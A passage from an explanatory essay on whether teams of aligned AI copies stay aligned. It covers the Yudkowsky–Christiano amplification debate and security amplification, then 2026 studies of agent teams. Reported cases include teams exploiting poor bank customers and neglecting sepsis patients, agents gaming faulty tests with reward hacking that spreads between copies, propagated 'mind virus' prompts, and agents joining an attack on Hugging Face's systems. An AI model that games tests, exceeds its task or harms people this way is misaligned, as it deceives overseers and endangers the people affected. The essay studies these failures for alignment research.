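3. So no copy can use its good aims to steer what the whole system does.
4. So good aims in every copy don't guarantee good aims in the composite.

The composite might still behave well, but there is no guarantee that it will. Yudkowsky allowed that some extra assumption could provide one, though he didn't know which assumption Christiano had in mind.

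Yudkowsky thinks a whole can understand something that none of its parts do, and that good aims can get lost between parts and whole in the same way. He draws the comparison with Searle's Chinese room, though Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the person following the rules doesn't. Suppose the room orders dinner in Chinese. The person inside may hate fish but can't tell which symbols order it, so their taste has no effect on the meal. Letting them write a different symbol now and then wouldn't help. Likewise, kind people who carry out the steps of a program they don't understand can't make the program kind.

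Step 2 depends on whether understanding can be divided among many copies, which is still an open question. Step 1 is more plausible than it first looks, because many acts are harmless in one setting and harmful in another. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's plan, gives the example of killing a pigeon, which matters much more if the bird is the last male of its species than if it is one of thousands in a city. Some good habits do seem to need no view of the whole. For example, a clerk can refuse to falsify a receipt without understanding the company's strategy. But to judge acts that depend on the setting, a subagent would need either the full context, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work, or instructions that cover every such trade-off in advance.

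According to the same critique, whether an agent behaves well depends on what it is able to do. A spam filter may be safe as long as it can't affect which messages people send. A composite takes on larger tasks than its members and has more ways to do them, so matching their good behaviour on the old tasks isn't enough.

### Where would bad aims come from?

Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thought bad aims come from particular optimisation pressures, meaning processes that search for whatever scores highest on some measure. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such harmful process, combine them without adding one, and repeat. If that worked, the composite would have no source of bad aims, even if no copy could see the whole.

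He also conceded that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, which would put the plan "back to square one". It doesn't take much. Suppose an agent asked for a plan gives an honest one 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives a harmful plan that looks better than any honest one. A single call returns a harmful plan 0.1% of the time. Now suppose a composite collects 1,000 plans and has another copy choose the most impressive. The chance that it chooses a harmful plan is

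1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

The search has made a rare fault the usual result, even though the weights haven't changed and the copy that chooses means well. Yudkowsky described a more extreme case, in which the copies run something like an evolutionary search for whatever they approve of, and the search finds ways to fool them.

Retraining can build up the same pressure over several rounds. In an example from *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a person has several agents work on a plan and stops them all once one produces a plan the person likes. Developers then train the next agent to imitate this process, so it gets better at quickly producing plans the person will accept. After a few rounds, the agent may be very good at manipulation.

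Christiano gave an example that involves no obvious search. One copy asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another copy asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question seems harmless, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed and possibly wrong description of the user's values instead of continuing to listen to the user. He therefore thought the people in the tree would need not only good sense but also knowledge of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and he expected this to require new theory.

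His other worry was that a group might favour ideas that spread easily through it, and that such an idea could come to act like an agent with its own plans. Researchers would then need a way to recognise a goal of the group itself. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a formal framework for judging when a group of language models acts like a single agent with a coherent goal, and what that goal seems to be.

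### Can a group be harder to manipulate than its members?

Voting among copies, as in reliability amplification, doesn't help against an input that reliably makes the agent stop cooperating. Christiano calls such an input an attack and gives the example of a clever argument that persuades a copy to sabotage the work.

He proposed "security amplification" for this problem. The group uses meta-execution to break each large input into simpler pieces, so that no copy sees a whole manipulative message. Suppose a supplier sends a company's purchasing agent a long email arguing, step by step, that the agent should hide a price rise from its employer. An agent that read the whole email might come to agree. In the composite, one copy reads a paragraph and reports that the supplier claims to have the employer's interests at heart. Another reads the last line and reports a request to keep the new price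 secret. A third considers whether a purchasing agent should keep prices from its employer. No copy follows the whole argument, and the leader learns what the email asks for without reading the reasoning that might have persuaded it.

To make this more precise, Christiano suggested a rough measure of complexity. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions at random would come up with the question Q. Its complexity is then

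k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

so a question that turns up once in about a million tries has a complexity of 20 bits. If the group can break every input into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack, every piece is safe. A group built from such groups should be harder still to attack.

A piece is often simpler than the question it came from because many questions share it. For example, someone might ask when an event happened in order to work out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose that half the time, the person making up questions picks one of the 16 pieces of a random question. A piece is then simpler than the original question if someone who saw only the piece would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. So for pieces to be simpler, each split has to lose about five bits of information about the question.

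Developers could test whether simple questions are safe by generating many of them. Christiano estimated that ten people could make up about two million a year, and that with some refinements a team could check 100 million, or about 27 bits. He felt fairly safe assuming that this many questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, or about 100 bits. He didn't know at what point between the two attacks would begin. He was also sure that somebody would find a better definition of complexity.

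The main objection is that copies that see less can also do less. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. People learn French from countless examples, and much of what they learn is of little use if no copy may read a whole sentence. Christiano sketched a method that splits a sentence in two at every possible point, lists the meanings of each half and judges which combinations are plausible. He thought this would fairly easily find one reading of a subtly ambiguous sentence about restless schoolchildren, but that the other might require a much deeper tree and a search through a large database.

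He wrote that after enough rounds, the composite might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He thought this loss could be tolerable if the remaining simple questions were still enough to reason about anything, including how to use outside experts.

Security amplification also makes Yudkowsky's second premise more likely to hold. Limiting what each copy sees makes that copy harder to manipulate, but also less able to notice that the whole system is doing harm.

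### What happens when a team divides a task?

Researchers can test whether a composite keeps its agent's aims by comparing a model working alone with a team of copies of it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often refinanced their loans or paid late, many of whom were poor. In one run, a single agent refused to help exploit these customers and suggested a fairer plan. A team instead proposed targeting areas where households earned less than $45,000, and added paperwork to defend the bank against regulators.

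With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the single agent's proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 out of 1, and the teams' proposals 0.38. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap measured by the automatic grader. Copies with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while copies with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics. Some copies stopped emailing the ones that objected.

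This fits the first two premises well, since the good aims had little effect on copies that saw only part of the problem. But with Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks, falling from 0.48 to 0.05, though it didn't shrink on a task about recommending news articles. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

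Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

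A single copy of Claude Mythos Preview usually put the patients first. A team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model, did so 59 percentage points less often. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and five points or less for two more. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

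The programmers in these teams often tested only their own part of the program. When they did notice a danger to patients, they were more likely than a single agent to leave it to someone else or explain it away. Across all five models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 points higher than the team's. The difference fell to four points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the finished program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The adjustment is statistical and relies on another model's reading of the transcripts, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

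Having the copies review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one copy responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any part of the system, and give every copy the safety requirements in writing. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent and, for most of the models, nearly did so on the news task.

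The remedy makes step 2 false by having one member look at the whole program, which was possible because a single copy could understand all of it. If a task is too complicated for any copy to understand, as the textbook on general relativity may be, no copy can fill that role.

### Can cheating spread from one copy to another?

The argument so far has assumed that every copy keeps its own good aims. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether copies do so once they can see each other's work. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent again in each round it worked), models with fixed weights had to solve programming problems. One test for each problem required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if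 they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Vaid usually planted a record of teammates' work and changed one feature of it at a time. These results come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A team record with nothing in it | 6% |
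| No teammates, but a note that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |

In live teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. The table suggests that the note about acceptance caused this, since a single agent given the same note cheated just as readily. Much of the copying didn't depend on having teammates either, because most agents also repeated a cheat that they took for their own. Vaid found signs that agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, and also signs that it may simply have shown them a method that worked.

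In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network and labelled no submissions. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the task makes a large difference, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

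The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show which developer's models are safer, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In those experiments, cheating sometimes persisted after the agent that introduced it had left. Code review reduced cheating, but reviewers also rejected some honest work.

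*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) found a much weaker effect of bad examples in a randomised experiment. Teams of three agents worked on similar impossible tasks, with a scripted fourth member. When the fourth member said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated, and when it admitted to cheating, 66.2% did. Several differences might explain why the effect was smaller than Vaid's. Each agent had a different task, so there was no working code to copy, and no label marked a cheat as successful. Most agents also cheated without the admission, and the admission affected only models without a settled habit.

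These experiments challenge the assumption that a composite of well-behaved copies starts with good aims in every copy. An agent's policy includes what it does after it sees a teammate cheat, and testing the agent alone can't reveal that. The results are also relevant to Christiano's worry about ideas that spread through a group. The experiments don't test step 2, because every agent could see its whole task and knew the rule.

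Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied that worry more directly in *Mind Viruses* by deliberately producing such ideas. They had a model rewrite prompts over many generations and kept the versions that spread best among six agents working on shared code. Some agents abandoned their work to promote whale conservation or, with certain models, the supremacy of AI over people. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. Because the researchers chose which prompts to keep, the experiment doesn't show that a group of agents would produce such ideas on its own.

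Agents that work well together can still cause harm. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that this was outside their task. The independent evaluator METR concluded that they joined partly because they tended to help their peers.

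### Can a group behave better than its members?

Good examples can spread as well. When the scripted member in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, the share of agents that cheated fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, a larger change than the bad example caused. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 with two warnings. But once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

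Adding more agents can also reduce honesty. Wu and colleagues found that the leading models passed at least 93% of tests in which one teammate pushed for an unsafe shortcut, but pressure from several teammates in larger teams led to more unsafe approvals.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion made groups of three models more accurate than the average of their opening answers in all four areas tested. But a group can become more accurate without becoming more honest or careful.

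*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee about safety. Suppose one of three models gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the other two never do. Choosing a model at random produces that answer 6.7% of the time. A rule that gives each answer the middle of its three probabilities never produces it, because the middle value is zero. The paper's algorithm builds on this idea to keep the risk close to that of the safest models in the group, without needing to know which models those are. It sometimes has to refuse to answer, especially if the safe models rarely agree. It also needs models that differ, because three copies of one frozen agent give the harmful answer equally often, so the middle value is no safer than the agent alone.
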